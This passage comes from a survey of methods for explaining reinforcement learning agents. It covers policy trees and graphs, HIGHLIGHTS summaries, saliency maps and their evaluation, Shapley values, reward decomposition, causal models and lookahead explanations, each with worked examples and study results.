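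Ten actions need many more parameters than one. To limit the number of parameters, the algorithm adds and removes leaves during training. It splits a leaf that the agent reaches often and whose output hardly varies when the agent is doing badly, and it removes leaves that the agent rarely reaches.

Hirota and colleagues tested the trees in four simulated tasks. The hardest was a lunar lander in strong wind, with random noise added to its controls. Their results for that task also bear on the choice between imitating a network and learning directly:

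| Policy | Average return | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Large neural network | 269.6 | 4,866 |
| Tree fitted to that network's actions | 125.1 | 78 |
| Tree trained directly | 247.5 | about 75 |
| Fitted tree, then trained further | 258.7 | about 171 |
| Small network that forecasts its actions | 273.2 | 756 |
| Tree that forecasts its actions, fitted and then trained further | 246.2 | about 573 |

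The directly trained tree earned twice the return of the fitted tree, though the two are about the same size. The fitted tree's low score therefore probably comes from the imitation rather than from its small size. Hirota and colleagues fitted the tree only once, without VIPER's repeated rounds or weights, so this is not a fair test of VIPER. It does suggest that imitation is better used to start training a tree than to produce the final one. In the other three tasks, the fitted tree matched the network it imitated or came close.

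Hirota and colleagues used the forecasts for a new kind of check. They fed one agent's planned actions into a model of the lander to see whether the plan would end in a crash. Of 96 landings with a prediction, 17 ended in a crash. The check predicted 15 of these, typically about seven time steps ahead, but it also gave false alarms in 29 of the 79 safe landings. Overall it was right 67.7% of the time, less than the 82% achieved by always predicting a safe landing. This may be acceptable for a warning system, since a missed crash is worse than a false alarm, but users who get about two false alarms for every correct warning may start to ignore them.

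A tree with more than 500 parameters may also be hard to read, since each leaf holds a formula for every one of the ten actions. Most users would probably look at the forecast, which is easy to display, and leave the tree to engineers.

### Policies as graphs

*Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Topin and Veloso, 2019) represents a policy as an abstract policy graph, which, unlike a decision tree, shows where each action leads. Each node stands for a group of states that the agent treats alike and is labelled with the action the agent takes there. Each arrow gives the probability of moving from one group to another. A reader can follow the arrows to see what the agent will probably do over several steps, or look for loops in which it could get stuck.

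To build the graph, the algorithm takes a record of the agent's moves and first groups the states by action. It then looks for features that still make a difference within a group. For a feature with two values, 0 and 1, the importance is

I = (q₀ − q₁) × √(p₀ p₁)

where q₀ and q₁ are the average values V(s) of the states with each feature value, and p₀ and p₁ are the shares of the group that have it. Suppose that one group contains all the states in which the car brakes, that half of them involve a wet road, and that the average value is 10 on a dry road and 6 on a wet one. The importance of wetness is then 4 × 0.5 = 2. If this is the largest importance in any group and exceeds a chosen limit, the algorithm splits the group into wet and dry. It continues until no feature exceeds the limit, and then counts the recorded moves between groups to get the probabilities.

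Topin and Veloso tested the method on an invented manufacturing task, in which making one item uses up others. One node in an example graph covers every state in which the agent holds items 2 and 3, and its action is to make item 1. Item 1 requires exactly those two items, so a person could confirm that the agent had learned the recipe. In a version with 32,768 states, a graph built from a tenth of them showed correctly, more than 93% of the time, whether a feature mattered. The graphs also stayed small. As the number of states rose from 32 to more than a billion, the number of nodes grew more slowly than the number of items.

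The method groups states in which the agent takes the same action and expects a similar return. Two states in the same group can still have different futures, for example if one leads to a small reward soon and the other to a large reward later. The graph also assumes that the next group depends only on the current one. Its predictions of later actions were consistently correct when the task involved no chance, but with chance involved, they became gradually less accurate for actions further ahead. These tests were all computational, and Topin and Veloso were still running their user study when they published.

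Other researchers have built similar graphs that group states differently. Saulières lists some that use human-written conditions and one that describes each group in a sentence. Two further methods, for agents with memory, convert a recurrent neural network into a finite-state machine, which has a fixed list of internal states and an action for each.

### Readable rewards and states

The second-largest group of works explains the task instead of the policy. Much of it concerns the reward function, since people who know what an agent was trained to pursue can often guess how it will behave.

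Bewley and Lécué (2022) use a tree for this purpose. People compare pairs of an agent's runs and say which they prefer, and the algorithm learns a reward function that fits their answers. Each test in the tree concerns the state or action, and each leaf gives a reward. Saulières reproduces an example for a simulated four-wheeled vehicle that has to reach a target area without hitting obstacles. An engineer could read such a tree to check whether the learned reward captures what the people wanted.

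A tree of this kind scores one step at a time, so it is poorly suited to a goal with stages, such as "fetch the parcel, then deliver it". Several groups write rewards for such goals as finite-state machines, which track how far the agent has got. Other researchers make the states readable. For example, Goel and colleagues (2018) developed a method that learns to pick out moving objects in Atari games, so that users can see what the agent is tracking.

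A readable reward leaves much of an agent's behaviour unexplained. The can-collecting robot's reward function fits in one line, but working out whether the robot should recharge or wait when its battery was low also required the transition probabilities and two equations. An agent may also have learned its task badly, in which case its behaviour does not follow from its reward.

### Summaries of how an agent behaves

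A policy summary shows people selected examples of an agent's behaviour so that they can judge it by watching, as they often judge a driver or a footballer. The examples are selected because watching everything would take too long and most of it would be dull.

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, base the choice on each state's importance, which they define as

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

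For an agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value, this equals VIPER's weight. In their driving example, a choice between two turns has low importance if both lead to similar arrival times, while a motorway exit has high importance because missing it causes a long delay.

The HIGHLIGHTS algorithm runs the agent in simulation and computes the importance of each state the agent reaches. It keeps a short list of the most important states so far, replacing the least important one when a new state scores higher. A single state would be hard to interpret, so the algorithm saves a clip around it. In the experiments, a summary had five clips of 40 states each, with ten states after the important one and the rest leading up to it. The algorithm chose the clips from 50 simulated games, and after each selection it skipped the next 50 states so that clips would not overlap.

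This can produce five clips of nearly the same situation. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV therefore compares each new state with the most similar state already in the summary, and replaces that one if the new state is more important. A less important but different situation can then stay in the summary.

Amir and Amir tested the summaries with three Ms. Pac-Man agents, trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. Participants watched summaries of two agents and chose the one they would want to play for them, and they received a small payment if they picked the better player. In the first experiment, with 40 people, the odds of a correct choice were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with clips from the start of play, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The clips from the start misled participants in one comparison, perhaps because the best agent took more risks early on.

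The second experiment, with 48 people, added the diversity variant. In the hardest comparison, between the two weaker agents, the odds of a correct choice were about four times as high with this variant as with the basic version. The variant made no significant difference in the other two.

Participants were not always more confident when they were more accurate. Amir and Amir suggest that people who see only a short summary do not know what it left out. They also warn that viewers may give a striking event too much weight, because a summary does not show how often such events happen.

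### Importance according to whom?

The most serious weakness of HIGHLIGHTS is that it relies on the agent's own Q-values. Suppose the self-driving car has never learned to brake for a child near the kerb. Its Q-values for braking and driving on will be nearly equal, so the state will have low importance and the summary will leave it out. A person checking the summary for dangerous gaps in the car's abilities would miss this one.

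Amir and Amir acknowledge the problem. They found a significant preference for HIGHLIGHTS over the two simpler kinds of summary only for the best-trained agent. One possible reason is that the weaker agents' Q-values were inaccurate, and another is that weak agents have fewer skills to show. Amir and Amir propose combining the importance scores of several agents, which would help as long as the agents do not all make the same errors.

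Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) met a related difficulty in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, when they applied HIGHLIGHTS-DIV to deep neural networks playing the Atari version of Pac-Man. That version has nine actions, some of which do the same thing in many states, such as "left" and "up-left". The agents had largely ignored some actions, so the lowest Q-value was often arbitrary. Huber and colleagues therefore measured importance as the gap between the two highest Q-values.

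The correction is sensible, but it also changes what counts as important. The original formula gives the can-collecting robot's low-battery state an importance of about 0.7 and its high-battery state 0.4. The new formula reverses their order. The low-battery state drops to about 0.2, because waiting is nearly as good as recharging, while the high-battery state stays at 0.4. The original formula measures how much the agent could lose, whereas the new one measures how much it matters that the agent takes its first choice rather than the next best.

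Huber and colleagues tested whether a summary is more useful when it also shows what the agent was responding to. They added saliency maps, which are heat maps of the parts of the screen that most affected each choice. Participants saw either HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips or clips of situations the agent was likely to meet, with or without the maps, and then compared agents and described an agent's strategy.

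People who saw the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips did better on both tasks and were more satisfied than people who saw other clips. The saliency maps did not significantly improve performance in most cases, though there was some evidence that they helped people identify what information an agent relied on. A check also showed that the maps did not sufficiently reflect the network's last layers, which turn what the network has detected on the screen into Q-values. The result is therefore stronger evidence against raw heat maps of this kind than against combining the two sorts of explanation. A follow-up, *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), pairs the summaries with reward decomposition instead.

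*Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019) selects the states from which a learner could best reconstruct the rest of the policy, rather than ranking states by importance. It tests the summaries by asking people to predict the agent's actions in states they have not seen. The selection depends on an assumption about how people generalise from examples. Huber and colleagues, summarising this line of work, write that people predict better when the assumption matches their reasoning, but that they may reason differently in different settings.

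Comparing two agents requires a different way of choosing which states to show. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that if both agents act alike in the most important states, their HIGHLIGHTS summaries can look alike even when one agent is far better overall. Its method instead builds the summary from states in which the two agents disagree.

More recent work replaces the video with text. *From Actions to Words* (2025) introduces SySLLM, which uses a large language model to describe the agent's behaviour. Its user study compares these descriptions with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos of three agents in a small grid world: one that pursues the goal, one that is short-sighted and one that acts at random. Participants have to pick the agent that matches a summary, which is a better test than asking whether they like the summary. A text can state a general habit that a viewer would have to infer from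 clips, but it can also be false, whereas a clip shows something the agent actually did.

### Visual tools

Visual analysis is the smallest of the four groups, and most of its tools are for experts who need to debug an agent. PolicyExplainer, a broader example by Mishra and colleagues (2021), combines eight tools in one interface, according to Saulières. Some show how often the agent takes each action and what return it expects across the states. Others let the user inspect a single state or run, or ask "Why?", "Why not?" and "When?" about an action. The answers name state features, so the interface works only if the user understands those features.

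Other tools display what happens inside the network. Zahavy and colleagues (2016) recorded the internal activity of DQN agents during Atari games and plotted it on a two-dimensional map, so that states the network represents in similar ways appear close together. They studied the clusters and the movements between them, and concluded that the network had learned to group states in a hierarchy. This method examines the network directly instead of through a surrogate, although reducing the activity to two dimensions distorts some of the distances. A person also has to mark out the groups and work out what the states in each have in common, and Topin and Veloso give the large amount of human work involved as a limitation.

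## How is a single action explained?

An engineer could tell the passenger that the car braked because a child was near the kerb, or because driving on might have ended in a collision. The child is a feature of the present state, and the collision is an expected outcome. Most research on explaining actions uses one of these two kinds of explanation. Saulières lists 54 works on features and 31 on expected outcomes.

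### Saliency maps

When an agent's input is an image, its features are pixels, and the usual explanation is a saliency map. Some methods compute the map from gradients, which measure how much an action's score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Others build an attention module into the network and display the weights the module gives to different regions. Perturbation methods alter part of the image and measure how the output changes, so they don't need access to the network's internals.

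Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blur one small patch at a time:

I′ = I × (1 − M) + A × M

I is the current frame, A is a blurred copy of it, and M is a mask that is strongest at the chosen pixel and fades out around it. The multiplication is pixel by pixel. If the patch covers the ball, the network becomes less certain where the ball is. A grey square would also hide the ball, but it would add edges and a colour that were not there before. The saliency of the patch is

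S = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

where π(I) here stands for the list of raw scores, one per action, that the network turns into probabilities. The method squares the change in each score, adds the squares and halves the total. Greydanus and colleagues repeat this for every fifth pixel, and they make a second map in the same way from the network's estimate of the state's value.

Greydanus and colleagues' Pong agent won more than 95% of the time, often with a shot that the built-in opponent could not return. The maps suggested that, as the ball approached, the agent's choice depended almost entirely on the position of its own paddle and hardly at all on the ball. The researchers concluded that the agent had learned a fixed routine, which worked because the ball and the opponent always moved in the same way. Before seeing the maps, they had thought from watching it play that it lured the opponent to the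 bottom of the screen and then aimed at the top.

That conclusion is an interpretation of the maps, but another of their experiments had a known answer. They trained agents to imitate an expert and added "hint pixels" at the top of the screen that revealed the expert's move. Control agents saw random hints and had to learn from the game itself. The two kinds of agent played indistinguishably, but their maps clearly differed in all three games. Greydanus and colleagues then showed videos of both agents to 31 students and asked which had the more robust strategy. The share choosing the control agent rose from 35.5% without the maps to 58.1% with them.

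### Which action does the map explain?

The formula adds up changes in the scores of all the actions, although the user has asked about only one. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with a chess position in which the best move is bishop to b6. White's queen has nothing to do with this tactic, but earlier methods highlight it because removing the queen would lower the score of every move.

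Their correction, SARFA, checks two things. One is whether removing a piece makes the chosen move less attractive relative to the others. SARFA converts the Q-values into shares that add up to 1,

P(s, a) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, b)

with the sum running over all actions b, and calculates Δp, the fall in the chosen move's share. The other check is whether the remaining moves keep their values relative to each other. For this, SARFA computes shares among the remaining moves only and measures how far they shift, using a standard measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D. It then sets K = 1 / (1 + D), which is 1 when nothing has shifted. The saliency is the harmonic mean of the two numbers:

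S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

The result is low if either number is low. Suppose, for example, that the bishop move has a Q-value of 2 and two alternatives have Q-values of 1 and 0.

| Piece removed | New Q-values | Sum over all actions | Change in the chosen move's Q-value | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 1, 0, −1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Knight that protects the bishop | 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.62 |
| Pawn that blocks another move | 2, 1, 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.36 |

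The third column shows the formula of Greydanus and colleagues applied to the Q-values. The formula does not distinguish the knight from the pawn, and it gives the irrelevant queen nearly as much weight. The fourth column shows an earlier correction by Iyer and colleagues (2018), which still highlights the queen. SARFA does not highlight the queen, and it ranks the knight above the pawn.

However, reducing the pawn's score is not always desirable. A child near the kerb may barely change the value of braking but make driving on far worse. The child's presence is an excellent reason to brake, but SARFA would partly discount it because it works by lowering the value of an alternative. Someone who asks "why brake rather than drive on?" needs this kind of reason.

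Puri and colleagues tested the maps on 40 fairly strong chess players, who solved 15 puzzles with or without help:

| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 77.5 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.4% | 67.0 seconds |
| Greydanus and colleagues | 40.8% | 71.0 seconds |
| Iyer and colleagues | 24.6% | 102.3 seconds |

Players did worse with either of the older maps than with no map, so a poor explanation can do harm. However, the study measured whether a map helps players find a good move, and a map could do that without matching the program's own calculation. SARFA works by removing pieces, so it also cannot show that a square was important because it was empty.

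### Testing what people read into the maps

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) reviewed how researchers were using saliency maps and found 46 claims about agents, across 11 papers, that rested on such maps. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only three came with further experimental evidence. Some could not be tested, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

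They then tested three plausible claims of their own by changing the state of the game itself, so that the agent saw a normal screen of a different situation. They used three kinds of saliency map throughout.

In Breakout, players knock bricks out of a wall with a ball, and good agents open a tunnel through the wall so that the ball can bounce behind it. Saliency maps highlight the tunnel, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the highlighted area should move with the tunnel. Atrey and colleagues shifted the whole wall sideways and found that the tunnel became less salient in some positions and more salient in others. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the pattern. The agent's response depended on where the tunnel was, so it had not learned about tunnels in general.

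In Amidar, a game resembling Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. One possible explanation was that the agent used the score to keep track of its route. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, reset it at intervals, replaced it with random numbers or made it count down. The agent's performance suffered to different degrees, but the salience of the score followed almost the same course each time. The salience therefore correctly suggested that the agent depended on the score, but did not show how the agent used it.

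The third claim was that Amidar's enemies became more salient as they came closer, which would suggest that the agent was watching out for them. Atrey and colleagues got this impression from looking at the saliency maps. But over 1,000 frames they found no substantial relationship between distance and salience, and moving the enemies closer or further away had almost no effect on salience.

"Exploratory Not Explanatory: Counterfactual Analysis of Saliency Maps for Deep Reinforcement Learning" concludes that saliency maps are a tool for exploring an agent's behavior rather than explaining it. Its experiments are mainly evidence against the interpretations people draw from the maps. A map can correctly show that an area of the screen affected the agent's choice even if the viewer is wrong about why.

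### Testing the maps themselves

*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) tested whether the maps reflect the network at all. It compared five perturbation methods on DQN agents for four Atari games, using 1,000 states from each game.

One test replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, a layer at a time, starting with the output layer. A map that depends on what the network has learned should change greatly. Most methods passed, but the maps of Greydanus and colleagues changed comparatively little when the output layer was randomized. This is a serious fault because that layer affects the decision most directly.

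Huber and colleagues tried two fixes. Covering patches in black instead of blurring them made little difference, but scoring only the chosen action, instead of all the actions together, made the maps depend much more on the output layer. This supports the criticism by Puri and colleagues with evidence that does not rely on human judgement. However, the agents in the benchmark output Q-values, and Greydanus and colleagues designed their method for agents that output a policy, so the fault may be less serious for those agents.

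The other test began with a black or randomly coloured screen and restored the pixels from most to least salient, about 1.2% at a time. If a map is right, the network's output should recover quickly. Huber and colleagues measured the recovery of two outputs, the Q-value of the chosen action and its advantage, which is that Q-value minus the value of the state.

No method did well at everything. With a black screen, SARFA was best at recovering the advantage in three of the four games. Covering patches in black was often better for the Q-value, which largely reflects how good the situation is overall. Every other method regularly highlighted the in-game score, since a high score is a sign of a good situation, but none of the SARFA maps the researchers examined did.

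The results also depended on what "removing" a pixel meant. With a randomly coloured screen, maps made of random numbers beat every method at recovering the advantage in Frostbite and Space Invaders. SARFA improved when it used noise instead of black patches, but on the black screen it then did about as badly as the random maps. So a saliency map shows how sensitive an agent is to a particular kind of disturbance, and users need to know which kind.

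Supporters of saliency maps have mostly responded by improving and testing them. SARFA and the repaired scoring rule are two examples. According to Saulières, Xiong and colleagues (2024) have since built a benchmark that measures the fidelity, stability and computing time of feature-importance methods. There is also a good case for using the maps to explore, as Atrey and colleagues recommend. Maps showing that their weak Ms. Pac-Man agents were ignoring the ghosts led Greydanus and colleagues to check the reward function, where they found evidence for the cause: the agents received no penalty for being caught.

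### Shapley values

Many agents receive a list of numbers instead of an image, such as speed, distance and temperature. Researchers often score these features with Shapley values, which come from the mathematics of sharing out credit in a team. The idea is to let the features join one at a time, note how much the result changes as each one joins, and average over every possible order. For feature i out of n, the value is

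φᵢ = Σ [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] × [v(C with i) − v(C)]

The sum runs over every set C of the other features, |C| is the number of features in C, and v(C) is the result when only the features in C are known. For a policy, v(C) is the probability that the agent takes the action in question.

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives an example with two features, the direction and distance of a destination shown on a road sign. Two self-driving cars reach the sign at a junction and turn right. Car A follows the direction and ignores the distance. Car B turns right if it sees either the direction "right" or the distance "10 miles". Both choose at random when they lack the information they use.

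| Probability of turning right | Both known | Direction only | Distance only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car A | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Car B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

With two features there are two orders. For car A, learning the direction raises the probability by 0.5 whether it comes before or after the distance, so the direction gets ½ × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5 and the distance gets 0. For car B, the direction adds 0.5 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so it gets ½ × (0.5 + 0) = 0.25. The distance also gets 0.25. In both cases the credit adds up to 0.5, the difference between the probability when both features are known and when neither is. Shapley values are the only way of sharing credit that always adds up to this difference, gives interchangeable features equal credit, gives nothing to a feature that never changes the result and combines consistently when two policies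 are mixed.

Both cars always turn right when they can read the whole sign. Their explanations differ only because the cars would act differently if part of it were covered. A trained network usually has no defined behaviour for missing inputs, so Beechey and colleagues average the agent's choices over the states that share the known features, giving more weight to states the agent visits more often. This avoids impossible combinations, such as a car that is parked and moving at 100 km/h. However, a feature the policy never uses can get credit if it usually accompanies one that the policy does use. Treating the features as independent gives the unused feature no credit but allows impossible combinations again.

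Earlier researchers mostly applied SHAP, a popular software package for computing Shapley values, directly to their agents. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, object that the package assumes independent features, and that its users had not worked out what the results meant for a reinforcement learning agent. Some had used it to explain the agent's value estimates, for example, which can be misleading. In a small grid where the best move is always north, the predicted return from moving north (its Q-value) is 8 in the two lower squares and 9 in the two upper ones. Knowing that the agent is in the lower row changes the predicted return from 8.5, the average, to 8, so the row gets a Shapley value of −0.5. Yet the agent would go north and collect the same return without knowing its row.

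A feature can also determine an agent's choice without affecting its value estimate. In noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent, an agent that plays perfectly always draws, so its value estimate is always 0 and every square gets a Shapley value of 0, even the two squares that force the agent to block a line. Beechey and colleagues therefore separate a feature's influence on the agent's choice, on the return it actually gets and on a prediction of that return. For example, a road sign can decide which way a car turns without affecting its journey time, if both routes take the same time.

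Computing exact Shapley values requires a result for every set of features, and the number of sets doubles with each added feature. Twenty features give more than a million sets, so practical methods have to estimate the values. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers this estimation.

LIME is an alternative that needs less computation. It makes many slightly altered copies of the present state, records the agent's output for each, and fits a weighted sum of the state's features to those outputs, giving more importance to copies closer to the original. The weights on the features are the explanation. The weighted sum is a surrogate model only for states near the present one, and it can be wrong if the policy changes abruptly there.

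### Counterfactual states

A counterfactual state is a state close to the real one in which the agent would have acted differently, such as the same street with the child further from the kerb. Unlike a list of scores, it shows the passenger what would have had to be different for the car to keep going. It can also show that the absence of something mattered, which removing pieces from a chessboard cannot.

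STACHE finds such states by searching, which is impractical when the state is an image. According to Saulières, Olson and colleagues (2021) generate the image instead. One network is trained to compress the game screen into a code that contains no information about which action the agent will choose. Another is trained to rebuild the screen from that code and the agent's action probabilities. To get a counterfactual, the user keeps the code but changes the probabilities, for example to favor "move left" instead of "move right", and the second network generates a matching screen.

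The generated screen may not be a possible state of the game. In one Ms. Pac-Man example, the method of Olson and colleagues produced a screen without Ms. Pac-Man to explain why the agent moved right. A later method by Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) produced a screen that showed her at least partly, in a safe area on the left. A player could learn something from that screen about when the agent moves left.

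Even a realistic counterfactual state may be of little use if nobody could bring it about. Gajcin and Dusparic (2024) therefore look for counterfactual states that the agent could reach from its current state through its own actions. Saulières lists only five works on counterfactual states, compared with 32 on saliency maps.

### Splitting the reward into parts

All of the methods so far describe what the agent was responding to, but not what it stood to gain.

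Reward decomposition gives each kind of reward its own Q-value. With the earlier figures for the can-collecting robot on a low battery, this separates the reward for cans from the penalty for rescues:

| Action | Cans | Rescues | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recharge | 12.4 | 0 | 12.4 |
| Wait | 12.2 | 0 | 12.2 |
| Search | 12.9 | −1.2 | 11.7 |

Searching would bring in more cans than recharging, so recharging is better only because it avoids rescues. Neither recharging nor waiting leads to a rescue, and recharging is better than waiting because it brings in slightly more cans in the long run. So the right explanation depends on which alternative the user has in mind.

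Juozapaitis and colleagues (2019) call the list of differences between two actions a reward difference explanation. Their agents learn the separate Q-values during training. The agent has to update each Q-value on the assumption that its next action will be the one with the highest total. If it updated the Q-value for cans using the best next action for collecting cans, that value would describe a robot that ignored rescues.

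A reward with many parts gives a long list of differences, so Juozapaitis and colleagues also define a minimal sufficient explanation. Suppose a car stays behind a lorry instead of overtaking, and that staying behind has these invented advantages and disadvantages:

| Part of the reward | Staying behind compared with overtaking |
|---|---|
| Collision risk | +4 |
| Fuel | +2 |
| Comfort | +1 |
| Journey time | −4.5 |
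| View of the road | −0.5 |

The disadvantages add up to 5. The explanation includes the fewest advantages that outweigh them, which are collision risk and fuel, with a total of 6. It then includes the fewest disadvantages needed to show that both advantages matter. Journey time is enough, because its disadvantage of 4.5 is greater than the advantage of 4 that would remain without the fuel saving. The explanation leaves out comfort and the view of the road. An engineer could tell the passenger that the car stayed behind because this was safer and saved fuel, although it would take longer.

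This requires a reward whose parts make sense to people. The figures are also the agent's own estimates, so if the car underestimates the danger of overtaking, the explanation will repeat the mistake. The explanation is still useful for understanding why the agent acted as it did, and it may help an engineer find the error.

*Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson et al., 2020) compared this approach with saliency maps. Its 124 participants, who had no training in AI, watched an agent play a simple strategy game. One group saw saliency maps, another saw bar charts of the decomposed rewards, a third saw both and a fourth saw neither. Only the group that saw both understood the agent significantly better than the group that saw neither. But that group also found the task much more demanding, and in some situations it was worse than all the other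 groups at predicting the agent's next action.

The result suggests that features and expected rewards cover different parts of what the user wants to know. Either might still help alone, since a study with groups of about 31 people can easily miss a modest benefit. The result also shows that people can understand an agent better in general and still fail to predict its next action, so a study that measures only understanding or only prediction may give the wrong impression.

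### Causal models and belief maps

A reward difference shows what the agent expects to gain from an action but not how the action produces that gain. To explain how, Madumal and colleagues (2020) use a causal model, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, including the effects of the agent's actions. In the driving example, braking would lower the car's speed, which would shorten its stopping distance and so reduce the risk of a collision. Another arrow would lead from speed to arrival time. When a user asks why the car did not drive on, the system follows the arrows for braking and for driving on, then reports where the results differ.

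Madumal and colleagues draw the diagram by hand, so explanations omit any influence they overlook. According to Saulières, Yu and colleagues (2023) learn the diagram from the agent's experience and extend the approach to continuous actions. Both diagrams describe how the environment works, but the network may have learned to brake near children without representing stopping distance. The explanation would then give a good reason for braking, but not necessarily the agent's reason.

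The taxi display of Yau and colleagues (2020), described earlier, is closer to the agent's own learning. It comes from a belief map, which shows the future a Q-value stands for by recording how often the agent expects to be in each later state. Later visits count for less, just as later rewards do. For the robot that recharges on a low battery, the map would contain 6.2 searches on a high battery and 3.8 recharges. Each search brings in 2 cans and recharging brings in none, so the total is 6.2 × 2 = 12.4, which is exactly the Q-value.

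Many different futures can add up to a Q-value of 12.4, so nobody can work out the belief map from the Q-value afterwards. The agent has to learn both together, so the method can't explain an agent that was already trained without a belief map. A belief map also doesn't show the order of events. It would show which streets the agent predicted the taxi would pass through, but not which the taxi would reach first if two routes overlapped.

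### Looking ahead from one decision

With a simulator, an explanation can show the order of events even for an agent that is already trained. *SPOTting the Future* (Gozlan and Goldman, 2026) does this with SPOT, a method that builds a tree of possible futures from the present state. SPOT draws 100 actions from the agent's policy, simulates each distinct action once, and repeats this from every new state until the tree is three steps deep.

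SPOT then compares two paths through the tree. One follows the action that the policy chose most often at each step. The other starts with the second most common action, then follows the most common ones. For each path, SPOT tracks rewards, value estimates and other signals such as queue lengths. It discards the weak trends and combines the rest to advise a human operator whether to trust the agent, watch it or intervene.

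Gozlan and Goldman tried this on a simulated set of traffic lights. They blocked a lane with a stationary vehicle just beyond the range of the sensors, so the agent could not see the queue that built up. Shortly afterwards, the agent strongly favoured keeping the current setting, and SPOT advised the operator to switch to another because it predicted shorter waits. Shapley values for the same decision showed which sensor readings had influenced the agent, but those readings looked normal and did not reveal the problem.

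The example illustrates a real weakness of explanations that look only at the present state. But SPOT detected only the consequences of the blocked lane, and the lane itself appeared clear at every level of the tree. SPOT presumably detected those consequences because its simulator already contained the stationary vehicle. Operators of real traffic lights would not have this advantage unless someone had already added the accident to their simulator. Because SPOT simulates each action only once per state, the tree also omits other outcomes that could occur by chance. Gozlan and Goldman plan user studies but have not yet run any, and a single scenario cannot show how often the advice to intervene would be right.

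Some agents already build a tree of possible futures to choose their actions. Monte Carlo tree search, a common planning algorithm, simulates many futures before each move and explores the promising ones more thoroughly. The resulting tree records how the agent reached its decision, whereas SPOT builds its tree afterwards. But the search tree contains thousands of counts and averages that most people could not interpret.

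*Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues, 2026) uses a large language model to answer questions about a Monte Carlo search tree. The model works out which state and action the user means. The system then checks whether the search explored that part of the tree enough and, if not, runs more simulations from that point. Finally, the model writes an answer using the recorded visits, values and risks.

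They tested it with 21 questions about an agent crossing a slippery frozen lake with holes in it. The model identified the right state for 20 questions but the right action for only 15, and 15 of the answers contained all the evidence they were looking for. An answer can contain the evidence and still be wrong. In their example, the answer gives the risk of moving down as 34.1% in one paragraph and 78.4% in the next, and it omits one of the four possible moves without saying why. Users would have to check the answer against the tree, which the system should make unnecessary.

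SPOT and the tree-search explanations resemble explanations of sequences. They show several steps in order, and they compare an alternative with what the agent would do, much as a counterfactual sequence does. But the steps are there to explain the choice at the root of the tree. If SPOT drew a new sample, it could show a somewhat different path and still explain why the lights should or should not change now. The distinction is less clear for one of Lu and colleagues' test questions, about why going right and then down is the most reliable way to the goal, because it concerns two actions together.

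A lookahead explanation is also a forecast. If the passenger who arrived twenty minutes late had one from the moment the car turned onto the ring road, it might show a clear road and an early arrival. This would explain the turn but not the delay, because the lorry broke down and the car chose to stay in the queue only later.

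## How is a sequence of actions compared with an alternative one?

The passenger who arrived twenty minutes late may want to know what would have happened if the car had left the queue, or had never taken the ring road. To answer, an engineer has to compare the real journey with a counterfactual sequence, in which one or more actions were different. Saulières lists six works that make such comparisons, nearly half of the work on sequences. In two, the user proposes the different actions, and in three, a program searches for actions that would have led to a better result. The sixth, by Stefik and colleagues (2021), compares the sequences by the types of risk they involve.

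### Turning a question into a policy

In *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (2018), van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues use an agent that crosses a grid to reach a goal while avoiding traps, a forest and a monster. A user might ask why the agent goes up and then right instead of right to the wall and then up. They call the agent's route the "fact" and the user's route the "foil".

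The simplest way to simulate the foil would be to force the agent through the user's moves. Van der Waa and colleagues instead make those moves more attractive and let the agent choose in its usual way:

Q_foil(s, a) = Q(s, a) + Q_bonus(s, a)

The can-collecting robot, for example, has Q-values of 12.4 for recharging on a low battery and 12.2 for waiting. If a user asks why it does not wait, the bonus for waiting has to exceed 0.2 to make the robot choose that action.

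The agent learns the bonus in simulation, where each action the user proposed earns an extra reward. This reward shrinks with the distance d from the state the user asked about, in proportion to

w = exp(−(d / σ)²)

where σ is a setting. At a distance of σ, 37% of the extra reward remains, and at 3σ almost none does. The agent therefore follows the user's suggestion at first and gradually returns to its own policy. Another setting controls how literally it follows the suggestion. At one extreme it takes the proposed action whenever it is close enough to the starting state, and at the other it may do something else first if that creates more chances to take the proposed action later.

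Both policies then run from the same state in a model of the environment. Classifiers translate the results into terms such as "next to the monster" or "in the forest", and the explanation lists the consequences of the agent's route that the user's route doesn't have.

The simulation produces a single route for each policy by always moving to the most probable next state. This makes the explanation easy to read, but it can hide a serious risk. If each step has a 10% chance of going wrong, the simulated route never goes wrong, but a real run of ten steps would go wrong at least once about 65% of the time.

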